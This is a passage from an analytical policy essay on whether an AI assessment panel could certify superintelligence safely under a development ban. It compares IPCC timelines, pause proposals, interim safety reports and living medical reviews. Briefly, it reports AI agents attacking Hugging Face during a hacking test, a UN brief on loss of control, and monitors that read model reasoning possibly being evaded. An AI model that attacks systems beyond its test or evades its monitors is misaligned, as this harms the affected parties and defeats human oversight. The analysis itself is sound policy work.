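The higher rates are doubtful, though. Published estimates run from 1.1 to 300 times a year, a spread Epoch AI blames on small datasets and shaky statistical assumptions. Some developers also train their models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of roughly three or four times a year. MIRI's figures also measure how quickly it gets cheaper to match a level that some model has already reached. They are better evidence of how soon a small developer could match a frozen frontier than of how soon anyone could go beyond it.

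A ban might also slow these gains. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, an older design needed about 6 times as much computing as the transformer in small training runs and 26 times as much in runs 30 times larger. If savings generally grow with the size of the run, developers who cannot do larger runs will gain less from new methods. But models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks improvements in training data better explain this.

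Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well, although they call this "normally a bad idea". They say the transformer equalled about two years of ordinary progress, and that another such invention could arrive with little warning. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used no new algorithms. If much of the recent gain came from better data, this check would miss part of that gain. Scher and colleagues accept that some progress may be impossible to stop, and that people may find new ways to prompt an old model that make it perform much better.

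The research ban also relies on watching people. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, with perhaps a few hundred critical to frontier work. That number may matter less as AI does more of the research, because a small covert team with good agents could do work that once needed many of the people on an inspector's list. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes its staff moving from writing code themselves, to copying snippets from chatbots, to working with agents that can write entire files. METR's November 2026 assessment attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

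Scher and colleagues foresaw this difficulty. They write that once someone has trained a model that can substantially automate AI research, a treaty must control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would need more invasive measures than their draft contains. In November 2025 they thought the draft would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that is harder to assume a year later.

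A ban could also leak through countries it doesn't cover. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Chinese companies often let anyone download their models, so much of what they learned would spread further.

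The frontier would therefore stay nearly still only if a ban covered computing power, research and the use of AI for research, and nearly every country with advanced chips obeyed it. A weaker ban would give the panel more time, but the panel would still fall behind.

### Whether the ban would last long enough

The pauses that AI companies have tried so far are very short by the IPCC's standards. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That September, Anthropic's chief executive gave the attack as one of two reasons for slowing down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to make models safer.

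A year is too short for any recent IPCC special report. Two years would be enough only for the quickest, the one on 1.5°C, and only if governments had already agreed on its outline. A panel that started work when Amodei's slowdown began would probably still be drafting when it ended. The systems it was assessing would also have changed, because he wants companies to keep training models while taking more time over safety.

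A pause can also delay AI progress by much less than its own length. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies may use a much more capable model to build better ones, and Anthropic committed to try 14 days. Lifland (2026) modelled the effects for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks. He also estimates that delaying a large training run by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that pausing one activity causes little delay if the others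 continue.

Treaty proposals and scenarios for governments assume much longer delays. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so". *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes measures to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Scher and colleagues want a halt of "potentially decades" and think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

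| Pause or delay | Length | Longest IPCC process that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | 2 weeks | None |
| Slowdown proposed by Amodei | 1 to 2 years | The 1.5°C report, counted from its outline |
| Scenario by the AI Futures Project | about 10 years | A full cycle |
| *A Narrow Path* | 20 years | Two full cycles |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Potentially decades | Several full cycles |

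The ten-year scenario leaves time for a full assessment, but AI would keep advancing, only more slowly. Four years of progress from mid-2026 would take about 14 years, so if the slowdown were even, a time horizon that now doubles every four months would double every 14 months. A yearly report would then be one doubling out of date when the next one came out. On Working Group I's schedule, the evidence would be 87 months old when the next edition came out, which is about six doublings. Models could by then handle tasks more than 70 times as long as at the report's literature cut-off.

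The MIRI draft would halt frontier AI development for as long as the treaty holds. It sets no end date, but a country may leave after giving 12 months' notice. That country would first have to surrender or disable its advanced chips, and other countries could still use sanctions, sabotage or even force to stop it from building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that such threats can fail, since North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and accepted sanctions rather than stop its weapons programme. If a major power were willing to accept the consequences, a panel could count on only the 12-month notice period, and every kind of IPCC report takes longer than that.

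The treaty's members would also meet every three years to review how it was working. A special report might be ready for the first meeting if the panel had already agreed on its outline when the treaty came into force. A report that took as long as Working Group I's would miss that meeting by more than a year.

### What a late report costs and what a stale one costs

If a regulator takes three years too long to approve a new medicine, patients go without a drug that would have helped them, and some may die. If it approves the medicine promptly but based on trials of an earlier formula, patients may be harmed by a drug the regulator has assured them is safe.

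A superintelligence panel could make the same two mistakes, reporting late or issuing a finding that is out of date. A late report would leave the ban in place, and so would an outdated finding of danger. An outdated finding of safety would lift the ban for systems that the evidence no longer described. Under a ban, then, a slow panel would mainly mean lost benefits. If companies could instead build anything that a panel had not yet found dangerous, slowness would be a safety risk, because a dangerous system would stay in use until the panel reported.

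Those benefits could be large. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But many of the benefits might not need superintelligence. The MIRI draft would allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Economic growth would still roughly double every year in the AI Futures Project's scenario, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would forgo useful capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

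A rough calculation shows how much a slow assessment would have to reduce the risk of human extinction to justify the delay. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. The calculation generously assumes that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths. Counting only people alive today, each year of delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. An assessment as long as Working Group I's would have to cut it by about 3 points, and one as long as the whole AR6 cycle by more than 5. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10%, so the longer assessment would have to remove more than half of it.

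The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would favour waiting. It also leaves out everything superintelligence might provide besides longer lives, which would favour speed. And it credits the panel with safety gains that would mostly come from researchers working during the ban. It would be fairer to compare a slow panel with a quick one under the same ban. Working Group I's timetable takes 39 months longer than a one-year report, and that extra time would have to lower the risk by about 2 more points. A second round of expert review might catch an error that serious, but nobody has shown that it would.

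A late report is also dangerous if the ban collapses before it arrives. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk of someone else's secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that a ban had a 10% chance of failing in any year. It would have a 90% chance of surviving a one-year assessment, a 64% chance of surviving one as long as Working Group I's, and a 46% chance of surviving one as long as AR6. After a collapse, companies or governments would go ahead with no certificate, which could be as bad as going ahead with an outdated one.

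The pressure to defect from a ban is visible before one exists. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) reports Amodei's condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Part 2 of his essay calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly for that reason. Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Lifland would pause AI research at once and try to negotiate a deal with China, but if China were determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. So even a strong supporter of slowing down would not keep to a ban in all circumstances.

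Critics can also object that a ban with a slow certifier is in effect permanent. A delay of six or seven years doesn't by itself make a ban permanent, but the objection is stronger if governments can keep postponing the report, as they have done with AR7's timetable, or if no evidence could ever be good enough. The conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting their halt include "a years-long track record" of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence. Researchers can build the track record on existing models. It is much less clear how they could agree that the methods work on a system nobody is allowed to build.

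Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much. He compares it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but calls today's models a "gold mine". If he is right, a freeze now would give a panel something worth studying for several years. A sceptic could still say that today's models would teach us as little about superintelligence as bacteria do about human psychology. A ban that never lifts is the right result for people who think superintelligence is uncontrollable, but those who signed the Statement expecting to meet its conditions would have reason to object.

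### When a slow assessment would be affordable

A slow assessment could work under a treaty like MIRI's if the United States, China and nearly every other country with advanced chips kept to it for at least five years, which is some months longer than Working Group I's process. The treaty would also have to control the use of AI agents for research, which the current draft does not do. The panel would need a reporting deadline, so that governments could not prolong the ban simply by disagreeing about the timetable. Under these conditions, most of the obsolescence problem would disappear, because a study of a model from the first year would still describe the frontier in the fifth.

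No slowdown that companies have proposed comes close to meeting these conditions. If training continues during a one- or two-year slowdown, a panel needs to report at least yearly.

Even under the strict treaty, the evidence would stay current only until the ban lifts. Developers would then resume training, with larger runs and whatever they had learned in the meantime. If the length of tasks their models can handle doubled every four months, it could be eight times as long after one year. Scher and colleagues propose that development resume in a single project under global monitoring, which should make the change slower and easier to see. But the panel's certificate would still be based on models that were obsolete by the time that project finished its first training run.

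## Interim updates between full reports

A panel that cannot finish a full assessment every year can still publish short reports on selected developments between full editions, as scientists already do for climate and AI. These updates have cut the age of the oldest evidence by almost six years in climate science, but so far by only a few months in AI.

### Two updates to the International AI Safety Report

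The International AI Safety Report began with an interim report in May 2024, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. That October, its writers began publishing shorter reports called Key Updates alongside the yearly report. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), has the same main title as the full edition. Bengio wrote in the update's foreword that AI was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) came out six weeks later.

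| Edition | Published | Newest evidence | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | Jan 2025 | early Dec 2024 | Capabilities, risks and safeguards |
| First Key Update | 15 Oct 2025 | Aug 2025 | Capabilities and selected risks |
| Second Key Update | 25 Nov 2025 | late Sep 2025 or after | Safeguards and risk management |
| Second report | 3 Feb 2026 | Nov 2025 | Risks from the most capable models |

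Australia's Department of Industry (2025) still counted only two updates when it revised its page *First key update* in June 2026. The team does not seem to have published a third since, and the second report has apparently had no update of its own.

Bengio chairs the updates, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl lead the writing, as they did for the second full report. Sixteen other people wrote the first update with them and eleven wrote the second, while the full report has a team of more than 30 and runs to 220 pages, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). An advisory panel with representatives from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD gives "technical feedback only" on the drafts, so no government has to approve the text.

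The writers seem to save most of their time on outside review. For the full report, specialists read early drafts, and then the advisory panel, senior scientists, companies and civil society groups comment on a combined draft. Bengio and colleagues list 18 industry reviewers for the 2026 edition, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, more than two dozen civil society organisations and dozens of informal reviewers. In the first update they thank five outside readers for comments, and in the second three. (The Australian department also credits four Australian organisations on its page about the first update. All four appear among the reviewers of the 2026 report, so it is unclear which text they read.)

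Each update also covers only part of the subject. The second covers how developers and governments manage risk, and leaves society's ability to absorb harm to the full report. Neither update covers copyright, bias, privacy or the environment, and the second full report dropped those topics to concentrate on the most capable models. The series' latest assessment of AI and copyright is therefore still the January 2025 edition, which relies on evidence from 2024.

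The updates took almost as long as the full reports to go from evidence to publication. Neither update gives a literature cut-off, but the newest dated figures in the first are from August 2025, six to eleven weeks before it appeared. The second includes Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released eight weeks earlier. The full report used evidence published before December 2025 and came out about two months later, on 3 February. The earlier estimate that a half-yearly update takes a month to publish was therefore optimistic. If publication took two months, the update's evidence would be eight months old, rather than seven, when the next update replaced it.

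An update helps mainly by replacing old findings before the next full report does. The October update replaced the first report's findings on capabilities when they were ten months old. Without it, they would have been 14 months old when the second report replaced them. If the time horizon doubles every four months, then after ten months models can handle tasks about six times as long as at the cut-off, and after 14 months about eleven times as long. An update in early August would have helped more, because the evidence would never have been more than about eight months old.

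Instead, the team published nothing for more than eight months and then three reports in 16 weeks. The full report replaced the second Key Update after only ten weeks. The same people lead the updates and the full report, and they probably could not do much more. A panel that relied on updates would need separate staff for them, or at least a fixed calendar. Researchers at Oxford have proposed reports twice a year, with ad hoc reports in between on urgent developments.

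### What the first update changed

Bengio and colleagues gave the clearest examples of what had changed in an opinion piece published the same day as the first update. The best models correctly answered about 5% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam at the start of 2025 and about 25% by October. The 50% time horizon grew from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August.

Neither figure corrected a number in the January report, because both measures came out after its writers had finished. The update gave policymakers a way to see how fast AI was improving, which they had not had before.

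The more important change was in the explanation for the progress. When the first report came out in January, models that reason step by step were new, and nobody knew how much they would matter. By October every major developer was training its models this way. Much of the improvement had come without larger training runs, which makes it harder to limit AI by limiting computing power, as MIRI's draft treaty would. A regulator who had based a computing threshold on the January report would have had good reason to reconsider it nine months later.

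The update also recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could no longer rule out that the models might help people make biological weapons. The tests had not shown that the models could do so, either. Bengio and his co-writers put an asterisk next to every source that an AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one, including every source they cite for those three decisions. This is a useful habit for a panel that has to work quickly, because the writers can include such evidence and readers can still discount it.

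Readers need to be able to compare an update's figures with those before and after it, and the team did less well at making this possible. In the update, the task length grew from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year, while the opinion piece starts from 40 minutes because it counts from January. Both imply that the task length doubled roughly every four and a half months, so they are consistent once the reader knows the dates. But in the International AI Safety Report (2026), the team wrote that AI agents could "reliably" complete some tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. "Reliably" evidently means a success rate higher than 50%. The team's press release for the same report mentioned tasks of "multiple hours". A minister's adviser who had noted "over two hours" in October could reasonably have concluded from the full report in February that AI had got worse.

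Speed also led the writers to use flawed tests. They cite an analysis by FutureHouse, a research organisation, whose title claims that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam are likely wrong. They cite it for a general remark that tests have shortcomings, but not where they report the 26% score. They also reported that the best models solved over 60% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 41% in late 2024. They warned that models had probably memorised some of its problems, since up to 35% of the models' text matched the test word for word, compared with 18% for similar tests. They could not warn about its faulty marking, because OpenAI reported that only in February 2026.

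A fuller review might have caught the first problem, but no review in October could have caught the second. A short update can at least be corrected soon by the next one, if the updates continue.

### The UN panel's first brief

The UN General Assembly explicitly allowed its scientific panel on AI to publish between annual reports. In resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, it asked for a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the panel may also write briefs on particular topics "as it deems necessary" and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The panel's staff describe the updates as being "on its work", so they could be progress reports rather than new findings.

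The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries. They first met on 3 March, elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and published a preliminary report on 1 July, ten months after the resolution and four months after their first meeting. The IPCC's quickest recent special report took nearly three years. The panel was faster partly because the UN does not review or approve its findings. Its fuller report is due in 2027.

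Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects in the panel's July report, from AI science and economics to culture and child safety. The report is much broader than the International AI Safety Report and covers several topics that Bengio's other team dropped.

Ten days after the panel published its report, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities, according to OpenAI's own account of the incident. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, so the panel could not have covered it. The panel responded with a brief on 21 September, the first time it had used its right to publish one. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release about the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that researchers had long warned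 could lead to loss of control: a goal that people did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said that all three had come together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

The brief came out ten weeks after the attack and less than four weeks after METR published its own investigation. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. That is very fast for a committee of 40 people from every region. The speed probably depended on others having already investigated, because the panel's job is to assess existing research and it has no mandate to inspect a company's systems.

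The brief shows how quickly an annual finding can become unreliable. In February the second International AI Safety Report, which Bengio co-wrote, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks. By September the panel he co-chairs could not assure anyone that people can reliably control AI agents even today.

The two statements do not quite contradict each other, because they define loss of control differently. The February statement defined it as AI operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control", while the September statement defined it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. OpenAI stopped its agents, so the July attack would not count under the February definition. The panel also distinguished what the attack had shown from what might happen with more capable agents, and did not predict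 a severe loss of control. An expert who compared the two documents carefully could work this out, but a legislator who had written the February finding into law would have had a definition that the attack did not meet and a reassurance that few experts would still give.

According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, 22 countries declared on the same day that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the brief and pointed to a call for governments to consider an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene them when AI crosses a capability threshold. The presidents and ministers must have negotiated the declaration beforehand, so the brief cannot have been its main cause. But the brief gave them a more recent source to cite than the July report.

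### Annual climate indicators

Climate scientists have a more systematic update. Since 2023 a group led by Piers Forster of the University of Leeds, many of whose members wrote parts of AR6, has published a yearly paper called *Indicators of Global Climate Change*. They recalculate the main figures in the Working Group I report with the latest data, using the IPCC's methods as closely as they can. A journal reviews the paper, but governments do not approve it.

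One of these figures is the remaining carbon budget, which is how much carbon dioxide people can still emit while keeping a given chance of limiting global warming to a given level. For an even chance of staying within 1.5°C, AR6 estimated a budget of 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. Forster and colleagues estimated 250 billion tonnes from the start of 2023 and 130 billion from the start of 2025.

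A reader who had only AR6 could have tried to update the budget by subtracting emissions. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year, so five years of emissions would have reduced the budget by 200 billion tonnes to 300 billion, more than twice the updated estimate. The rest of the fall came from new data and revised estimates, including of how far the world had already warmed. At current emissions, 300 billion tonnes would last more than seven years, and the updated budget about three.

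The paper on 2024 came out in June 2025, when its evidence was about half a year old. That evidence will be about a year and a half old when the next paper replaces it, compared with more than seven years for the Working Group I report.

Yearly updates to climate indicators work well because the quantities and methods stay the same. The carbon budget figures of 500 and 130 billion tonnes, for example, measure the same thing at different times. AI has few measures like that, because models become too capable for the tests. A panel could still publish yearly AI indicators if it ran the old tests alongside the new ones for a while, as METR did when it measured the same models on both its old and its enlarged task sets. But many of the findings that matter most to a certifier, such as whether monitors can still follow a model's reasoning, would not fit in a table of indicators and would need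 a new written assessment each time.

The climate group also updates only selected figures. It does not reassess how climate change affects farming or which policies cut emissions most cheaply, so much of what Working Groups II and III cover must wait for the next cycle.

### Why an update leaves a permit in place

An interim update informs readers that something has changed, but it doesn't affect what anyone is allowed to do unless a law or treaty gives it that effect. Similarly, if a manufacturer recalls a car model for faulty brakes, the owner learns of the fault, but the car's MOT certificate stays valid until it expires.

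Neither AI series has any legal effect at present. After the September brief, OpenAI had the same legal duties as before it.

The same would be true under a ban that scientific consensus can lift, unless the ban provided for updates. Suppose a panel certified in January that developers could build superintelligence safely if they monitored its reasoning, and an update in July reported that the newest models could evade the monitors. The ban would already be lifted, and developers could continue until a government or the panel started a separate process to restore it. If that process needed a consensus among governments, those that wanted development to continue could delay it, as some have delayed the AR7 timetable.

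A legislator could avoid this by writing the effect of an update into the law, for example by suspending a permit as soon as an update reports a failure of the safety method the permit relies on. A small team could document such a failure quickly. Restoring the permit is harder, and a document that five outsiders have read would be a weak basis for it.

Giving updates legal force would also make them more contested. Governments and companies now have little reason to fight over a Key Update, which is partly why Bengio's team can publish one with so little review. If a sentence in an update could stop a company's training run, the company's lawyers would want to see the draft, and governments would want to do more than give technical feedback. The extra review would probably use up some of the time that updates save.

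An update may also never appear. The UN panel is allowed to write briefs but doesn't have to, and nobody obliges Bengio's team to publish a third Key Update. A permit that lapses only when an update reports a problem would remain valid if the writers ran out of money or were busy with the next full report. To be safe, the law would have to make the permit expire unless a new update confirmed it by a fixed date.

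## Rolling assessments revised as evidence arrives

In a rolling assessment, writers revise any finding whenever new evidence changes it, rather than publishing full editions with interim updates between them. Medical researchers have the most experience of working this way, and they call the result a living review.

### How a living review works

A systematic review gathers all the studies on one question, such as whether a drug prevents deaths, using a search method described in advance. Reviewers judge the quality of each study and often combine the results into a pooled estimate, an average that gives more weight to more precise studies. In *Living Systematic Reviews*, Elliott, Turner and colleagues (2014) proposed updating reviews as new evidence arrives, because conventional reviews were badly out of date. More than a year commonly passed between the last search and publication. Two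 years after publication, 23% of reviews that had not been updated lacked evidence that would have substantially changed their conclusions.

In a living review, researchers keep searching for new evidence. *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a plan for one such review, calls for the team to search every three months and assess what it finds. If a new study could substantially change the overall findings, the team adds it, recalculates the estimate and publishes a numbered version that highlights the new evidence.

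Elliott and colleagues also matched the amount of checking to the size of the change. If a search finds nothing, only the date of the last search changes. If a new study barely moves the estimate, an editor alone can check the revision. Outside reviewers do a quick review only when the estimate or the conclusions change significantly. A panel on AI could save a lot of time this way, because most of its findings would not need a full review in any given month.

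### Remdesivir in the WHO guideline

The World Health Organization (WHO) used this method for its advice to doctors on COVID-19 drugs. WHO's *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2021) dates the first version, on corticosteroids, to 2 September 2020. Agarwal, Hunt and colleagues (2020) also published the guideline in a medical journal, as *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19*. By November 2023 the guideline was on its fourteenth version, after thirteen updates in 38 months, or about one every three months.

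WHO devoted the second version to remdesivir, an antiviral drug. Researchers released results from Solidarity, a large WHO trial, on 15 October 2020, before peer review, and WHO published its advice five weeks later. Its panel drew on four trials with 7,333 patients, according to SPS's *Therapeutics and Covid-19*, a summary for British pharmacists. The pooled estimate was 10 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 29 fewer to 11 more. The panel made a conditional recommendation, the weaker of its two grades, against giving the drug to any patient in hospital with COVID-19.

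The advice then changed twice, as *Update to living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (2022) and Medical Xpress' *Twelfth version of living guideline issued for drugs for COVID-19* (2022) report.

| Date | Patients | WHO's conditional advice on remdesivir |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 2020 | All hospital patients | Against |
| Apr 2022 | Mild or moderate illness, highest risk of going to hospital | For |
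| Sep 2022 | Severe illness | For |
| Sep 2022 | Critical illness | Against |

WHO revised its COVID-19 drug guideline about every three months, but its advice against remdesivir for severely ill patients stood for 22 months. The panel dealt with only a few drugs at a time. A rolling assessment can therefore look current while some of its findings are old, so a certifier who relies on one finding needs to know its date.

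The panel also changed its standard. For patients who were not severely ill, it had counted a drug's benefit as important only if it cut the chance of going to hospital by at least 6 percentage points. In the fourteenth version it lowered this to 1.5 points. By then it put the chance of going to hospital at 6% even for the patients at highest risk, so a drug would have had to prevent every admission to meet the old standard. Agarwal and colleagues give sensible reasons for the change, including lower rates of serious illness and more confidence that the drugs were safe. But deciding how much benefit is enough is a value judgement, and so is deciding how much risk from AI is acceptable. If a panel could revise its standard as easily as its evidence, it could lift a ban without learning anything new about the technology.

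### Why repeated testing raises the rate of false alarms

Researchers often call a drug effective if its result is statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that a useless drug would produce a result at least that extreme no more than 5% of the time. That limit holds for a single test. Each time researchers add data and test again, a useless drug has another chance to look effective by luck.

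| Number of tests | Chance of a false alarm, same data growing | Chance of a false alarm, fresh data each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |

The middle column comes from *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, a 1978 paper, and *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* gives the same figures for two, five, 20 and 100 tests. The last column is 1 − 0.95^n for n tests. The risk grows more slowly in the middle column because successive tests share data. With equal batches of patients, the fifth test shares four-fifths of its data with the fourth, so their results have a correlation of √(4/5), or about 0.89.

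Living reviews have no planned last test, and *Sequential methods for random-effects meta-analysis* notes that anyone who keeps updating with ordinary significance tests will eventually get a false positive. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. Researchers who plan five equally spaced tests, for example, can keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5% by using a threshold of about 1.6% at each. Trial sequential analysis requires very strong results early on and relaxes the threshold as the data approach the amount needed for a reliable answer. Elliott and colleagues suggested a Bayesian alternative, in which researchers start with a sceptical assumption about the drug that the data must outweigh. None of these methods has proved best in every setting, according to *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues,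 2026).

Natarajan and colleagues also report that a review needs no correction if it only presents the best current evidence, but that a correction may be important if a rule fixed in advance makes a decision depend on the result. A certification of AI would therefore probably need a correction, although an assessment could do without one.

The problem is worse for a certifier assessing a system that keeps changing. Suppose a safety test wrongly passes a dangerous model 5% of the time, and a developer submits five versions that are all equally dangerous. Each version produces fresh data, so the last column of the table applies, and the chance that at least one passes is 23%. With 20 versions it is 64%. This assumes that the errors are independent. If all the versions shared a flaw that the test couldn't detect, they would probably all pass.

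### Most living reviews lapse

De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, checked the 25 living reviews on COVID-19 from Cochrane, the best-known publisher of systematic reviews in medicine. By June 2023, 13 had received no updates and only four had received more than one. De Silva and colleagues call a review that is living in name only a "zombie". They compared 16 reviews of treatments and prevention with a full list of trials, and found that the reviews covered 118 relevant trials and lacked another 119, which had enrolled more than 36,000 people. Many review authors insisted that their conclusions were still right, and they may have been, since extra trials often confirm what is already known. But only one of the 20 reviews still labelled as living gave readers a way to see what had appeared since publication.

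Even the authors who kept updating were slow. A typical version came out about five months after its search, and a typical update followed 13 months after the previous version. The evidence would therefore have been around 18 months old when the next version replaced it, compared with 14 months for a yearly report like the International AI Safety Report.

Cochrane's record was not unusually bad. *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews* surveyed 76 living reviews and found a median of two publications each, including protocols. Natarajan and colleagues also report that 42% of the reviews with a planned schedule had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update, and that none of the 76 had a retirement notice.

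De Silva and colleagues interviewed six Cochrane authors about what went wrong. Funding ran out, clinicians went back to their normal jobs, and screening hundreds of poor studies was tedious. Editing also slowed. Cochrane published 18 of the 19 versions that authors submitted before October 2021 within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later, after it had reorganised its editorial process. One author said that by the time a review came out, "it's out of date again". The sample was small, though the six had worked on 14 of the 25 reviews.

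Researchers have measured the hours spent on living reviews more often than the money. In a pilot that Natarajan and colleagues describe, authors spent between five minutes and 32 hours a month on a living review, and teams screened between three and 300 records. This workload is modest, but teams have to sustain it every month for years.

The Pan American Health Organization kept updating its review of COVID-19 treatments, which grew from 44 studies in April 2020 to 924 randomised trials over 48 updates. WHO was also still revising its guideline when it issued *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2025). Both are public health bodies whose staff did this as part of their jobs, while most of the Cochrane authors fitted their reviews around other work. IPCC authors are also volunteers with other jobs, so a living IPCC report would probably lapse as the Cochrane reviews did unless somebody paid people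 to maintain it.

### Proposals for a living IPCC report

Climate scientists have a strong reason to want help reading the literature. IPCC authors assessed about 30,000 publications for AR5 and more than 66,000 for AR6, according to Chowdhary's *AI for IPCC*, but they cover a shrinking share of the research. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) reports that the studies the IPCC cited equalled about 60% of all indexed climate studies in its first assessment and about 15% in AR6. Some of that fall may reflect authors choosing better studies, but they could also be missing important ones. An AI-assisted search found nearly 29,000 studies of carbon dioxide removal, three to four times as many as earlier counts.

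Chowdhary, who works at a research institute in Austria, proposes an IPCC report that software would update continuously. For each topic in the AR7 outlines, the software would start from a few well-known papers, follow their citations in both directions and search for papers with similar meaning. A language model would discard the irrelevant papers and extract the main findings from the rest, linking each finding to the exact passage it came from. A different model would check each finding before the software added it to an online copy of the report with a date and a confidence score. People would review any findings the models were unsure about. As a first test, Chowdhary wants the software to find at least 90% of the papers that past IPCC reports cited. This is a plan, and he gives no results.

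Other researchers have tested parts of such a system in medicine. Natarajan and colleagues report that GPT-4o, screening titles and abstracts, kept every study that people judged eligible after reading it in full, and cut the simulated workload by 65% to 85%. In another experiment, two models extracted data from papers and agreed 87% of the time. Their answers were 94% accurate where they agreed. Where they disagreed, each model criticised the other's work, and the resulting answers were 76% accurate. Overall, about one item in twelve was wrong. OpenAI had already retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT when this overview came out in July 2026, so current models may do better.

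Al Khourdajie argued in September 2025 that AI tools for exploring the literature could not judge the quality of a study or weigh conflicting results, both of which IPCC authors do when they assign a level of confidence. Chowdhary's links to source passages would let a reader check any sentence but would not show whether the evidence for it was strong.

The main objections concern trust. In *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues describe thought experiments in which public acceptance of AI varies. Critics could use any trace of AI to discredit a report if many people distrust it, while groups with a political agenda could run the same literature through their own software and publish rival versions if many people trust it. Buck and colleagues also see a drawback to banning AI, because translation tools could help more researchers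 who are not native English speakers take part. In one survey, these researchers needed 91% more time to read a paper.

Continuous revision can make an assessment less useful as a shared reference. Governments rely on the IPCC for a stable account of climate science so that they don't have to argue about it again in every round of climate negotiations. If the text could change during a summit, delegates could argue over which version counted. A company applying for permission to train a model would have a similar complaint if an AI assessment panel changed a finding while the application was pending.

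Buck and colleagues expected the IPCC to struggle to agree on a comprehensive AI policy, because governments must approve one by consensus. In October 2026 the IPCC did agree on a process for AI use. A panel on AI safety would have an added difficulty, because the most capable tools for screening its evidence come from the companies it assesses.

### One AI safety finding, revised

Suppose a panel keeps a public list of findings about frontier AI and searches for new evidence every month. In July 2026 it publishes a finding about monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Under its rule, the panel must reopen the finding if any developer or outside tester reports that monitors have become much worse at following the reasoning of a deployed model.

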